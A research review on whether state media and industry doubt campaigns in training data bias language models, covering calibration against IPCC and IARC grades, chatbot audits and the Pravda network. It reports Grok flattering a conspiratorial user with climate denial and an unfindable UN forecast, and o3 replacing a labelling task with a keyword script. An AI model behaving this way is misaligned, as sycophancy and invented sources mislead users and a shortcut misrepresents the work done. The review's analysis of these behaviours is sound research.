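Both studies show a difference in finished assistants, but their evidence about its cause is correlational. Sincere patriotism, censorship of critics, unusually hostile English text or less thorough post-training in Chinese could each produce the same gap. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. State media defending allied governments could explain this, but so could a broader difference between Chinese and English writing. Since the judges only compared answers with each other, the result does not show which answer was more accurate.

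### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the sixth study, the team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, because a country's own media should supply much of the text in such a language. The team asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, institutions and leaders, in the local language and in English. The less free a country's press was, the more often the models answered more favourably in the local language than in English.

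The pattern held when the team used Spanish instead of English for comparison. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it is not just that some languages sound more positive. But countries without a free press may differ in many other ways, such as how much text in their language is online or how many of their critics live abroad and write in English.

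The differences between countries were much smaller for questions about leaders, especially with the Claude models. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's reluctance to judge political figures. If they are right, post-training can hide a slant on one type of question but not another, so a test of a finished assistant needs to include several types.

### The rerun on newer models

Most of the paper's models had been retired by the time it appeared in May 2026, so the team repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Co-author Solomon Messing reports that every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across the original 37 countries plus China, the correlation between press freedom and favourable local-language answers was −0.89. The usual formula gives a 95% interval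 of −0.94 to −0.80, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, though other differences between the countries could still explain the correlation.

The newer models also completed many more of the state phrases, but part of that increase may be due to a change in method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 before, and received different instructions. Another page, *Cross-National Audit*, says the rerun left out questions a model refused to answer, while the original study kept them. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%.

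In a comparison of nine newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. The developer's choices, or the rules the developer works under, may matter more in this case than the balance of text on the web. Retrieval could also cause a gap between languages. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that, for questions in a country's own language, AI systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore favour a government in one language even if its training data were balanced.

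The rerun did not repeat the training experiment, so the direct evidence of cause still comes from two small Llama models.

### How far the comparison with industry goes

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and publishes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. Industry campaigns partly meet the first two conditions. The American Petroleum Institute's plan for a "steady stream" of opinion columns resembles a government's distribution of scripts, and both kinds of text are usually free to read. Such text can influence a model even if nobody intended it to. Good Authority reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models so far, and the tobacco industry wrote most of its text before language models existed.

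The amounts differ, however. State wording appears in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, while the 53 contrarian think tanks and blogs in CARDS could have supplied at most about 0.15% of C4. The first figure counts documents and the second counts tokens, but that probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference. Companies also have less power than states over what others publish. They can withhold their own results, as the sugar industry did, but they cannot remove court rulings or other people's papers and news reports. In English, their claims about smoking or climate change compete with a very large scientific and journalistic literature.

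A smaller test by Waight and colleagues suggests how much that competition matters. They asked three models, in 56 languages, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. Where a country's official schedule differed from the American one, the models gave the American age 51–69% of the time. GPT-4o gave the country's own age about 8% of the time when 60% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and almost 17% of the time when 98% did. Official text thus seems to have had some influence on the answers, but usually less than the American schedule, which many other countries share. On smoking and lung cancer, the accurate answer is also the most widely published one.

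In the state-media studies, judges chose which of two answers was more favourable to a government. Their choices did not measure manufactured doubt, because a model can become more favourable without becoming less sure of anything. For example, the original Llama model said that China's local elections were fair "to a certain extent". After training on scripted news, it called them fair without that qualification, and so did the version trained on ordinary Chinese web pages. A doubt campaign should have the opposite effect, adding qualifications to a settled finding. The judges' choices would not show whether a model's confidence in that finding had fallen from 99% to 85%.

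The comparison with state media is closest for obscure subjects, such as a little-studied chemical, where one company or industry dominates the available text much as a government can dominate text in its national language. The same could apply to a campaign in a language with little scientific text online.

### Applying the design to second-hand smoke

Second-hand smoke would be a good subject for similar studies, because its link to lung cancer is settled and the tobacco archives can show which texts the industry paid for. Researchers would first have to collect those texts. For state media, they already have *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million articles. The tobacco archives are also large, but they mix published texts with internal papers that few people outside the companies read at the time.

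Researchers could then search an open corpus for shared five-word sequences, and search by meaning, with a tool such as SpecFi, to find paraphrases. In the Chinese case, 88% of the matches were outside known government and news sites, so searching only the websites of the tobacco companies and their front groups could miss many matches. People would again have to check a sample of the matches for pages that quote the industry only to criticise it. Such quotations could also affect the memorisation test, so it should use phrases that critics rarely quote.

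For the training experiment, researchers would train one version of a model on the industry's articles, another on independent articles about second-hand smoke, matched by year, length and type of publication, and a third on unrelated text. They should mix both sets of articles on smoke with ordinary web pages in realistic proportions, which the Llama experiment did not do. As in the proposed experiment on dorvane, they would measure the model's confidence instead of asking a judge which answer sounds better.

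The comparison between Chinese and English has no exact equivalent for tobacco, because the industry has no language of its own. Researchers could instead compare a model's answers in languages in which the industry published a lot about second-hand smoke with its answers in languages in which the industry published little. They could also compare answers to questions that use the industry's preferred terms with answers to questions that use neutral ones, although the model might just be following the user's wording. Testing real questions about smoking from chatbot users would show whether any difference reaches the public.

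The last study could use several dozen settled findings instead of 37 countries, ranked by the share of text about each that came from interested companies. If paid text lowers confidence, models should be less sure of the findings with the highest shares. But companies may put more effort into disputing findings that are newer or harder to explain, and models might be less sure of those anyway. The findings should therefore have the same expert grade and similar amounts of independent literature, and some should be findings that no industry has disputed.

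## How well models' confidence matches expert grades

The grades that the IPCC and IARC publish set a standard for how confident a model should be. A tester can hide the grade and ask the model to supply it. This measures how well a finished assistant's confidence matches expert grades. Because it measures only the end result of training, testers can't tell from a poor result which text caused it.

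### Hiding the IPCC's grades

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth built the main test of this kind in *CLIMATEX* (2023). In the three main volumes of the IPCC's latest assessment, their software found 8,094 sentences that end with a confidence label in brackets. They set aside 300 for testing: 50 graded low, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high. The model reads a sentence without its label and picks one of the four grades. In 2025 Lacombe and colleagues reported results for newer models.

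| Who or what answered | Correct grades |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| "High" every time | 33.3% |
| Three volunteers with no climate expertise | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model without search | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa, a small model trained on the other 7,794 sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

With 300 sentences, the 95% margin of error around 48.7% is about 5.7 points either way, so small differences between models could be due to chance. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025) tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.5-preview, on the same dataset. The best result, 51.33%, is within that margin.

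Part of a model's score comes from the wording of the sentences. When OpenAI's o3 received all 300 sentences at once, it declined to label them one by one and eventually wrote a short program that looked for certain words. The program gave sentences with "very likely" a high grade, those with "suggest" a medium one and those with "unlikely" a low one. It got 40.7% right, more than the volunteers did, without using any knowledge of the climate. RoBERTa probably picked up similar cues from its training sentences.

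Models may also match the grades partly from memory. In 2023 Lacombe and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 told the grades apart about twice as well in the volume published before its training data ended as in the two published later. They suspect that it recalled the text, although the volumes also cover different subjects. A model can recall an IPCC label without being confident in the finding, so it could recite "very high confidence" and still hedge when someone asks the question in ordinary words.

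Lacombe and colleagues attribute the 89.3% to better access to evidence. A simpler explanation is that the search found the IPCC's own sentence with its label. The reports are online, and the paper describes no step to keep them out of the search results.

In *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, Lu (2025) masked the confidence grades of 612 conclusions from the same IPCC reports and showed models the paragraphs of evidence that led up to each one. The models then graded each conclusion as low, medium or high confidence.

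| Model | With the evidence | With only a reference to the report section |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |

Answering "high" every time would have scored about 55%. The evidence helped every model, but none came near the 89% from the search test, even though they had one fewer grade to choose from. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and statements. Still, most of the benefit of search probably came from finding the label, so the search result is weak evidence that search would correct a model misled by its training data.

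### Carcinogens and longer reasoning

Lacombe and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 1,053 agents that IARC has classified. They reported accuracy of 60–66%, and 66.9% in one setting. Nearly half the agents on IARC's list are in Group 3, "not classifiable", so a model that always gave that answer would score about 47%.

They also varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning before it answered. On the IPCC sentences, accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a limit of between 64 and 192 tokens. It then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and rose back to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. On the IARC agents, even a little reasoning lowered accuracy, from 66.9% to 62.4%.

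Reasoning also made the model more overconfident at first. On the IPCC sentences, its average grade was 6% above the experts' average with no reasoning and 21.3% above with 384 tokens of reasoning. On the IARC agents, the gap grew from 15.6% with no reasoning to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

The paper's title, *Don't Think Twice!*, generalises from this one model. Accuracy also falls and then rises as reasoning increases, so the results don't support a simple rule that more reasoning is worse.

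### Models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published ClimateX or IARC results for the leading models of 2026. The nearest test is in biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 results from related experiments and asked how likely a hypothesis was to be true. One kind of hypothesis was that a given drug raises or lowers a given gene's activity in a line of cancer cells.

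Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol could tell true hypotheses from false ones fairly well. Given one of each, they would rate the true one higher about three times in four. But their stated probabilities were too low, and their overall scores were not significantly better than they would have been from assigning 50% to every hypothesis.

The leading models of 2026 can be underconfident even on a scientific question that no industry is known to have campaigned about, such as which genes these drugs affect. One likely reason is that the researchers built the test so that half of its hypotheses were true, while most hypotheses of this type are probably false. Telling the models to start from a 50% chance that a hypothesis was true improved their calibration somewhat. Anyone who finds underconfidence on a disputed subject has to rule out ordinary causes like this before blaming manufactured doubt.

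*Generics in science communication* (2026) found errors in the opposite direction, with models rating scientific conclusions higher than either laypeople or experts did. The paper suggests that developers may have trained models to trust scientific sources in order to reduce misinformation. If so, post-training could hide doubt that a base model had learned.

### What the direction of error can show

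Planted doubt should make models less confident than experts in well-supported statements. In most of their errors on ClimateX, however, models are too confident. With low scored as 0, medium as 1, high as 2 and very high as 3, the models' average grade was higher than the experts' in 16 of the 17 setups that Lacombe and colleagues list. The excess was 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.28 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Llama 3 70B. The models particularly overrated statements that experts had graded low or medium.

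The tendency to overrate "low" statements and underrate "very high" ones is less informative than it looks, because those grades are the ends of the scale and errors can go in only one direction. The averages for GPT-4 and the three volunteers in the 2023 paper show this effect.

| Expert grade | GPT-4 | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Medium (1) | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| High (2) | 1.88 | 1.89 |
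| Very high (3) | 1.98 | 1.88 |

GPT-4 was about one grade too confident in the weakest statements and about one grade too unsure of the strongest. A model that could barely tell the grades apart and guessed near the middle would make the same errors. GPT-4's low confidence in strong statements is therefore poor evidence that manufactured doubt affected it, just as its overconfidence in weak ones is poor evidence against such an effect. The IARC results have the same problem, because nearly half the agents are in a group where almost any mistake overstates the danger.

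The positive averages are evidence against a general loss of confidence in climate science. But campaigns attacked particular findings, and this average can hide underconfidence on a few of them, just as an overall calibration error can. If a hypothetical model were underconfident by 0.6 on 12 targeted statements and overconfident by 0.2 on the other 288, its average error would still be about +0.17.

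### Comparing targeted and untargeted statements

A better test would compare the statements that campaigns attacked with similar statements that they left alone. For each statement $i$, researchers would subtract the expert grade $g_i$ from the model's grade $c_i$. They would then compare the average difference for the targeted set $T$ with the average for the matched set $M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}(c_i - g_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(c_i - g_i)$$

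If planted doubt lowered the model's confidence, $\Delta$ should be negative.

Both sets need the same mix of grades because subtracting the expert grade still leaves an error that can vary with the grade. GPT-4's average error was −1.02 on the "very high" statements and +0.33 on the other 250. If all of a campaign's targets were graded "very high" and researchers compared them with the other statements, $\Delta$ would be about −1.35 even if the campaign had no effect.

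Here is how the test might turn out with 40 matched pairs, all graded "very high". The numbers are invented.

| Statements | Expert grade | Model's average grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 3 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Matched | 3 | 2.4 | −0.6 |

The model underrates both sets, and only the extra 0.3 could be an effect of the campaign. If the differences within the 40 pairs had a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error would be $0.9/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.14$ and the 95% interval would run from −0.58 to −0.02. This interval barely excludes zero, and halving its width would take 160 pairs. The ClimateX test set has only 50 "very high" statements, so researchers would need to draw on the full dataset.

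Researchers would also need to add facts to ClimateX, because it omits those without a confidence label, such as human-caused warming, a major target of contrarian claims. They could match each targeted fact with other unlabelled facts from the same reports and ask the model for a probability instead of a grade. For cancer, they could compare second-hand smoke with undisputed Group 1 agents. In both cases, they should choose the targets before testing any model.

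#### What else could cause a gap

Media attention is one alternative explanation. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) compared about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC reports and ten large American and British news outlets. The news claims tended towards the more severe end of the IPCC's ranges, with similar patterns in left- and right-leaning outlets. If campaigns attacked the findings that get the most coverage, emphatic news reports might raise a model's confidence in those findings and hide the effect of the doubt. Matching the two sets of findings by amount of news coverage would reduce this problem.

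Political controversy could also raise a model's confidence. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models with prompts from users with varying degrees of scepticism about climate science. Llama 3.1 8B asserted the scientific consensus about three times as strongly to the most sceptical users, Qwen2.5 7B showed a moderate increase, and Mistral 7B hardly changed. A model that responds this way might also sound more confident on any politically contested subject. This behaviour probably comes from post-training, so researchers should test the base model as well.

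Difficulty could produce a gap in the other direction if campaigns chose findings that would be harder for models even without the campaigns. A better way to control for this would be to ask the model undisputed factual questions about each subject and match the subjects by how many it gets right. Asking laypeople to rate the difficulty would not solve the problem, because the campaigns were aimed at them too.

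Even with well-matched sets, attributing a gap to a campaign would still require training a model with and without the campaign's text.

### How far to trust stated confidence

The comparison would also fail if a model's stated confidence were unrelated to whether its answers are right. The most encouraging evidence that they are related comes from Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions and had them state their confidence with each answer. Right answers had higher stated confidence than wrong ones in about 96% of comparisons for DeepSeek and 94% for Claude. These figures are imprecise because DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Claude only eight.

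Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found the reverse in four families of open models. The same measure was only 28–36%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of their questions were about things that do not exist, such as a medical syndrome with a made-up name, and the models were most confident when they invented an answer. The trivia test is probably the better guide to smoking and climate change, which are real and heavily documented. Mason and Anand's result is more worrying for obscure chemicals, about which a model may know little and make things up.

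Stated confidence is also a poor substitute for token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 open models and found an average correlation of only 0.135. In models with post-training, both measures tended to cluster near the top of the scale, where a small loss of confidence is hard to see. Where token probabilities are available, log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, would show such a loss more clearly. For example, a fall from 99.9% to 99% multiplies the doubt by ten and lowers the log-odds from 6.9 to 4.6, though it looks small as a percentage.

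#### Habits learned from text

Some of the confidence a model states may simply reflect habits of speech. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted percentages and hedging phrases in news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and old books. People use some percentages more than others. "100%", for example, is very common in newspapers, often in quotations from people who say they are certain.

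They then compared these counts with the answers of six commercial models, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.33 to 0.53 for hedging phrases and from 0.06 to 0.47 for percentages, so the models tend to prefer the expressions that people use most.

This is suggestive, but Ulmer and colleagues could not tell whether the models had trained on these texts, and people and models might both prefer round numbers for other reasons. The models' calibration on the same trivia questions also varied drastically depending on whether they were playing an employee, a crime suspect or a citizen meeting a monarch.

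Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of stated confidence in models whose training data is public. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence figure. They estimated each document's influence on the model's stated confidence by checking whether training on the document would adjust the model in a similar direction to training on the model's own reply.

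Documents on the subject had more influence than general talk about confidence in about 59% of comparisons for OLMo2-7B, but in only about 44% for the larger OLMo2-13B. These estimates are noisy and depend on a simple keyword search. If they are roughly right, paid text about smoking might change one model's stated confidence about smoking and barely affect another's, even if both had learned the same doubts.

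Post-training can also change how a model uses the whole confidence scale. Igoe and colleagues trained a model to give better probabilities in two areas of biology and tested it in a third. Its calibration carried over, but most of its skill at telling true hypotheses from false ones did not. Two assistants with identical training corpora could therefore state different levels of confidence in a settled finding because their developers trained them to use numbers differently.

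Hedging words are even less stable. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model has the same level of confidence each time it uses a phrase such as "it is likely". They estimated confidence by asking each question repeatedly and measuring how often the new answers contradicted the first. For GPT-5, their estimate of the confidence behind a phrase was off by an average of 0.11 within one set of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.26 on a different set. A model's "probably" may therefore express quite different degrees of doubt when the subject is smoking than when it is something unrelated.

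Comparing targeted and matched statements avoids some of these problems, because a general tendency to use round numbers or bold language affects both sets. It does not remove tendencies tied to a subject or a style of question, so both sets should use the same format. Researchers should also repeat each question in several wordings, because a gap of a few points that appears with only one wording could easily come from the wording. When Meyer and colleagues reworded a request for confidence in a fixed answer, the stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4–9% of the answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold.

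## What audits of chatbot answers show

People often tell a chatbot something about themselves, then ask whether vaping is safer than smoking or what to make of a climate conference. They rarely ask it to grade a sentence from a scientific report. Auditors imitate typical conversations and score the replies. Audits therefore measure the answers people get, which are the end of the causal chain, but few cover settled findings that an industry has disputed.

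### Climate answers and the user's apparent beliefs

During the COP30 climate conference in late 2025, the campaign group Global Witness tested ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok with two invented users (*AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas*, 2025). One liked scientists, had supported lockdowns and trusted mainstream media. The other disliked scientists, thought vaccines were dangerous and Covid-19 was not real, and preferred online influencers. Neither mentioned the climate. Both then asked the same seven questions, such as whether to worry more about the climate or the economy, and whom to trust for the truth about climate.

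According to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025), Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI all gave the conventional user reasonably reliable answers about climate change. Grok told the conspiratorial user that the climate "crisis" was uncertain and recommended "climate truth-tellers", including well-known spreaders of climate misinformation. It also cited a United Nations forecast, which Global Witness could not find, of food shortages under net-zero policies. ChatGPT named some sceptics to this user too, but it stated the consensus on human-caused climate change and warned that scientists dispute many of the sceptics' claims. Meta AI gave both users similar answers.

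Grok may have learned the phrases it used from contrarian text, but only one of the two users got them. Its training corpus was the same in both conversations, so the difference came from how it responded to the opening message. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It may begin in the corpus, because people who distrust vaccines probably also doubt climate science more often than others do, and a base model can learn that association. Post-training affects how far an assistant acts on the association. Meta AI's steady answers suggest that a developer can prevent answers from changing to suit the user. In an earlier test, one of Meta's open models asserted the consensus more strongly to sceptics than to other users.

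Global Witness quoted answers instead of scoring them, and it does not report repeating the conversations, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The test shows that Grok adapted to its user, but none of the seven questions asked whether people are warming the planet, so it does not show how confident any of the chatbots was in that settled finding.

Grok's maker, xAI, may have influenced an earlier version more directly. Grok 3's answer to a question about the urgency of climate change included the claim that "extreme rhetoric on both sides muddies the water", according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. Answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini matched the scientific consensus, as those from earlier versions of Grok had. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, quoted in NCSE's *What We’re Up Against*,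 guessed that xAI had programmed Grok 3 to give both sides. His guess is plausible because the web cannot have changed much between versions, but xAI could also have changed which parts of the web it used to train the model.

### Smoking and nicotine

The tobacco-control campaign STOP argues that models could have learned from old industry material and that chatbots may also find it while searching, but it measures neither effect. It also points to Reddit, where posts about nicotine pouches increased from 2019 to 2021 and more than half were favourable, though it accepts that an industry link is hard to prove.

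*What do AI assistants tell users about tobacco harm*, a small pilot on the Effective Altruism Forum, put ten questions to free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its author judged that 28 of the 40 answers contained an inaccuracy and 35 had at least slightly misleading framing. The errors mostly overstated the risks of vaping, pouches and heated tobacco, or understated the benefit of switching to them from cigarettes. If STOP is right, chatbots should instead play down the risks of nicotine products. Seven of the eight answers on heated tobacco exaggerated how much remains unknown, which the author called "manufactured uncertainty", though here the doubt worked against the companies that sell the product.

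The pilot's author was the only scorer, is not a tobacco researcher, asked each question once and did not record which answers used a web search. A larger problem is that the audits disagree about what counts as a good answer. STOP treats heavy "reduced-risk" framing as a sign of industry influence, while the pilot marked chatbots down for hedging about reduced risk, so the same cautious answer could pass STOP's audit and fail the pilot. The pilot's author acknowledges that authorities disagree about vaping, which makes questions about it poor tests for doubt about a settled finding. On an easier question, all four assistants correctly said that nicotine is not what makes cigarettes cause cancer.

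Peer-reviewed tests have concentrated on advice about quitting smoking. In *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines*, Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) tested three ChatGPT-based chatbots, including one from the World Health Organization, with 12 common search queries and compared the answers with US guidelines. According to GW Today's *Anti-Smoking Chatbots Provide Sound Advice*, 22% of the answers contained misinformation, especially about quitting "cold turkey" or with vapes, gummies, necklaces or hypnosis. Web folklore is a likelier source for much of this than cigarette companies, which have no obvious interest in promoting remedies such as necklaces.

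Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) reported a larger audit from the same university in *Same Question, Different Answers*. In April and May 2026, they put four questions about quitting to six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. They posed as 12 users aged 16 to 68 with different levels of expertise. They ran each combination of question, model and user five times with a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) and five times without one, which gave 2,880 answers. Software then checked each answer for seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms and prescription drugs.

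Without the system prompt, GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to the 40- and 68-year-olds. Some of this difference is appropriate, since US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents. Claude Sonnet gave self-described novices an average of 4.17 of the seven kinds of fact and self-described experts 2.74. The system prompt, which listed facts that every user should get, narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. This short prompt changed the answers a great deal without any change to the training data. Users of a commercial chatbot usually cannot see its system prompt.

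Yousefi and colleagues counted facts about quitting and did not test whether the models say that smoking causes disease. Research on alcohol has a similar emphasis. Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support*, simulated a week of conversations between a fictional person and seven chatbots to evaluate their advice on drinking problems. Researchers testing for manufactured doubt would instead ask the chatbots whether alcohol causes cancer.

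Bad answers are also common on subjects with no obvious connection to a doubt campaign. In February 2025 Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic. Because bad answers are so common, a wrong answer about nicotine is weak evidence of industry influence.

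### The complaint that models impose a consensus

Some critics think the training data biases models in the other direction. In January 2026, Nalven published the essay *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change* on the website of the climate scientist Judith Curry. Nalven reports asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 what drives climate change and how certain the answer is. All three supported the statement that more than 99% of scientists agree on human causes. Nalven then gave each model four documents: a magazine article, a US Department of Energy report that Curry co-wrote and two of Nalven's own essays. All three adopted the documents' "climate realism", which stresses uncertainty in projections. They would return to their first answer in a new conversation.

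Nalven concludes that models repeat the climate consensus because of "data corpus composition". Sources such as Wikipedia and government agencies state the consensus thousands of times, while the literature of climate realism is small. This explanation is partly right, because a model trained to predict text tends to match its training data.

But a corpus can be one-sided because the evidence is one-sided. Nalven declines to judge whether climate realism has scientific merit, and without that judgement nobody can tell whether the corpus misleads the models or informs them. The essay also doesn't count documents. Its statement that the realist literature is "tiny" came from Claude, which cannot inspect its own training data. The experiment changed the models' context but left their training data alone, so it is evidence about persuasion within a conversation. Nalven concedes that the same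 method might convince a model that the universe sits on a turtle. A useful control would have been to give the models four documents disputing that smoking causes cancer.

Nalven's better point is that models should separate observations from projections. Models were overconfident when tested against IPCC grades, which gives this some support. But Nalven's own grades can also be inaccurate. Nalven would give "medium-to-low confidence" to the estimate that doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3°C, while the IPCC's latest assessment assigns high confidence to a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with 3°C as its best estimate.

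Both complaints blame the corpus, and they could both be right about different statements. The following results would help to separate them.

| Test | If paid doubt lowers confidence | If mainstream text inflates confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Findings with the top expert grade | Less confidence in disputed findings than in similar undisputed ones | No such gap |
| Statements that experts grade low or medium | No general excess of confidence | More confidence than the experts have |
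| Retraining without industry-funded text | Confidence in settled findings rises | Little change |
| Retraining without news and advocacy text | Little change | Confidence in weakly supported claims falls |

The first two tests rely on expert grades, and Nalven objects to treating the IPCC as the authority. Later measurements would be a more neutral standard. Researchers could collect forecasts that mainstream scientists and their critics made before a model's training data ends. They could ask the model, without web search, how likely each forecast is to come true, then compare its answers with the temperatures and sea levels recorded since. They would need forecasts of many different quantities, since one unusually warm year could decide dozens of temperature forecasts.

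### The Pravda dispute

People arguing over Pravda, the pro-Kremlin network whose pages also turned up in Common Crawl, often confuse training with retrieval. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. It attributed this to the number of articles Pravda published, about 3.6 million in 2024. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots the next month and found little sign of such an effect.

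| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Repetition | None reported | Four sessions per chatbot in each of two cities |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to Pravda | 56 answers (12%) | 34 answers (8%) |

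The two studies found fairly similar rates of links to Pravda, so their results differ mostly in how often chatbots endorsed the claims. The wording of the questions explains part of this difference. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that Ukraine's president banned Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots accepted that premise. *Full list of prompts and an example of a request* (2025), the appendix to the second study, has a neutral version, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?"

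NewsGuard's headline figure also overstates how often an ordinary user would see a wrong answer, because a third of its prompts imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard gave the broadcaster DW an unpublished figure for the other two prompt styles, which Walter and Muros (2025) report in *Fact check* as wrong answers in "around 16% of all cases". If that means 16% of the 300 answers to ordinary prompts, the malicious prompts must have drawn wrong answers about 69% of the time. If it means 16% of all 450 answers, the rates were 24% for ordinary prompts and about 53% for malicious ones.

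The audits also differed in scoring and timing. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April, when chatbots with web search could already find NewsGuard's refutations. UTS (2025) reports that in an informal retest later that year, ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected two of the claims and linked to fact-checkers.

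Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to Pravda they found to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. Nearly all were in answers from Copilot. If Copilot had produced all 34, it would have linked to Pravda in 43% of its 80 answers to the narrow questions, a serious failure that is easy to miss in the overall rate of 8%. Gemini, however, supported false claims most often, giving 14 of the 21 answers that did so.

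Four of the 34 answers used Pravda to support a falsehood. Most of the others warned readers about the claim, but about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting only endorsed falsehoods leaves out this false balance.

The data-void explanation is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out deliberate influence. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful manipulation would have produced references across all types of question. But a campaign should have the most effect where it has the least competition, so the same pattern would appear if Pravda succeeded only on obscure subjects. They reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of aiming at gaps, but this copying could still affect chatbot answers even if the network didn't intend to exploit gaps. NewsGuard's own editor, Sadeghi (2025), also blames data voids. *AI and Data Voids*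 reports that every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly described the heavily covered massacre in Bucha as a Russian atrocity.

Neither study included questions about invented claims that nobody had published, such as "Did Zelensky ban Pinterest?" If chatbots said yes to 5% of those questions, the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found would be no more than the usual rate of error, and Pravda might have had no effect on it.

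The evidence about links mainly concerns retrieval, and none of it shows that a model learned a false claim in training. One chatbot in NewsGuard's test cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, which was only weeks old, so it almost certainly found the article by searching. The DFRLab also describes the earlier investigations, including NewsGuard's, as showing effects on retrieval. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same stories from other Russian sites. *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study found links to Russian state sources in almost one in five answers about Ukraine. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported in July 2026 that chatbots were still linking to such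 sources.

### Tracing an answer to its cause

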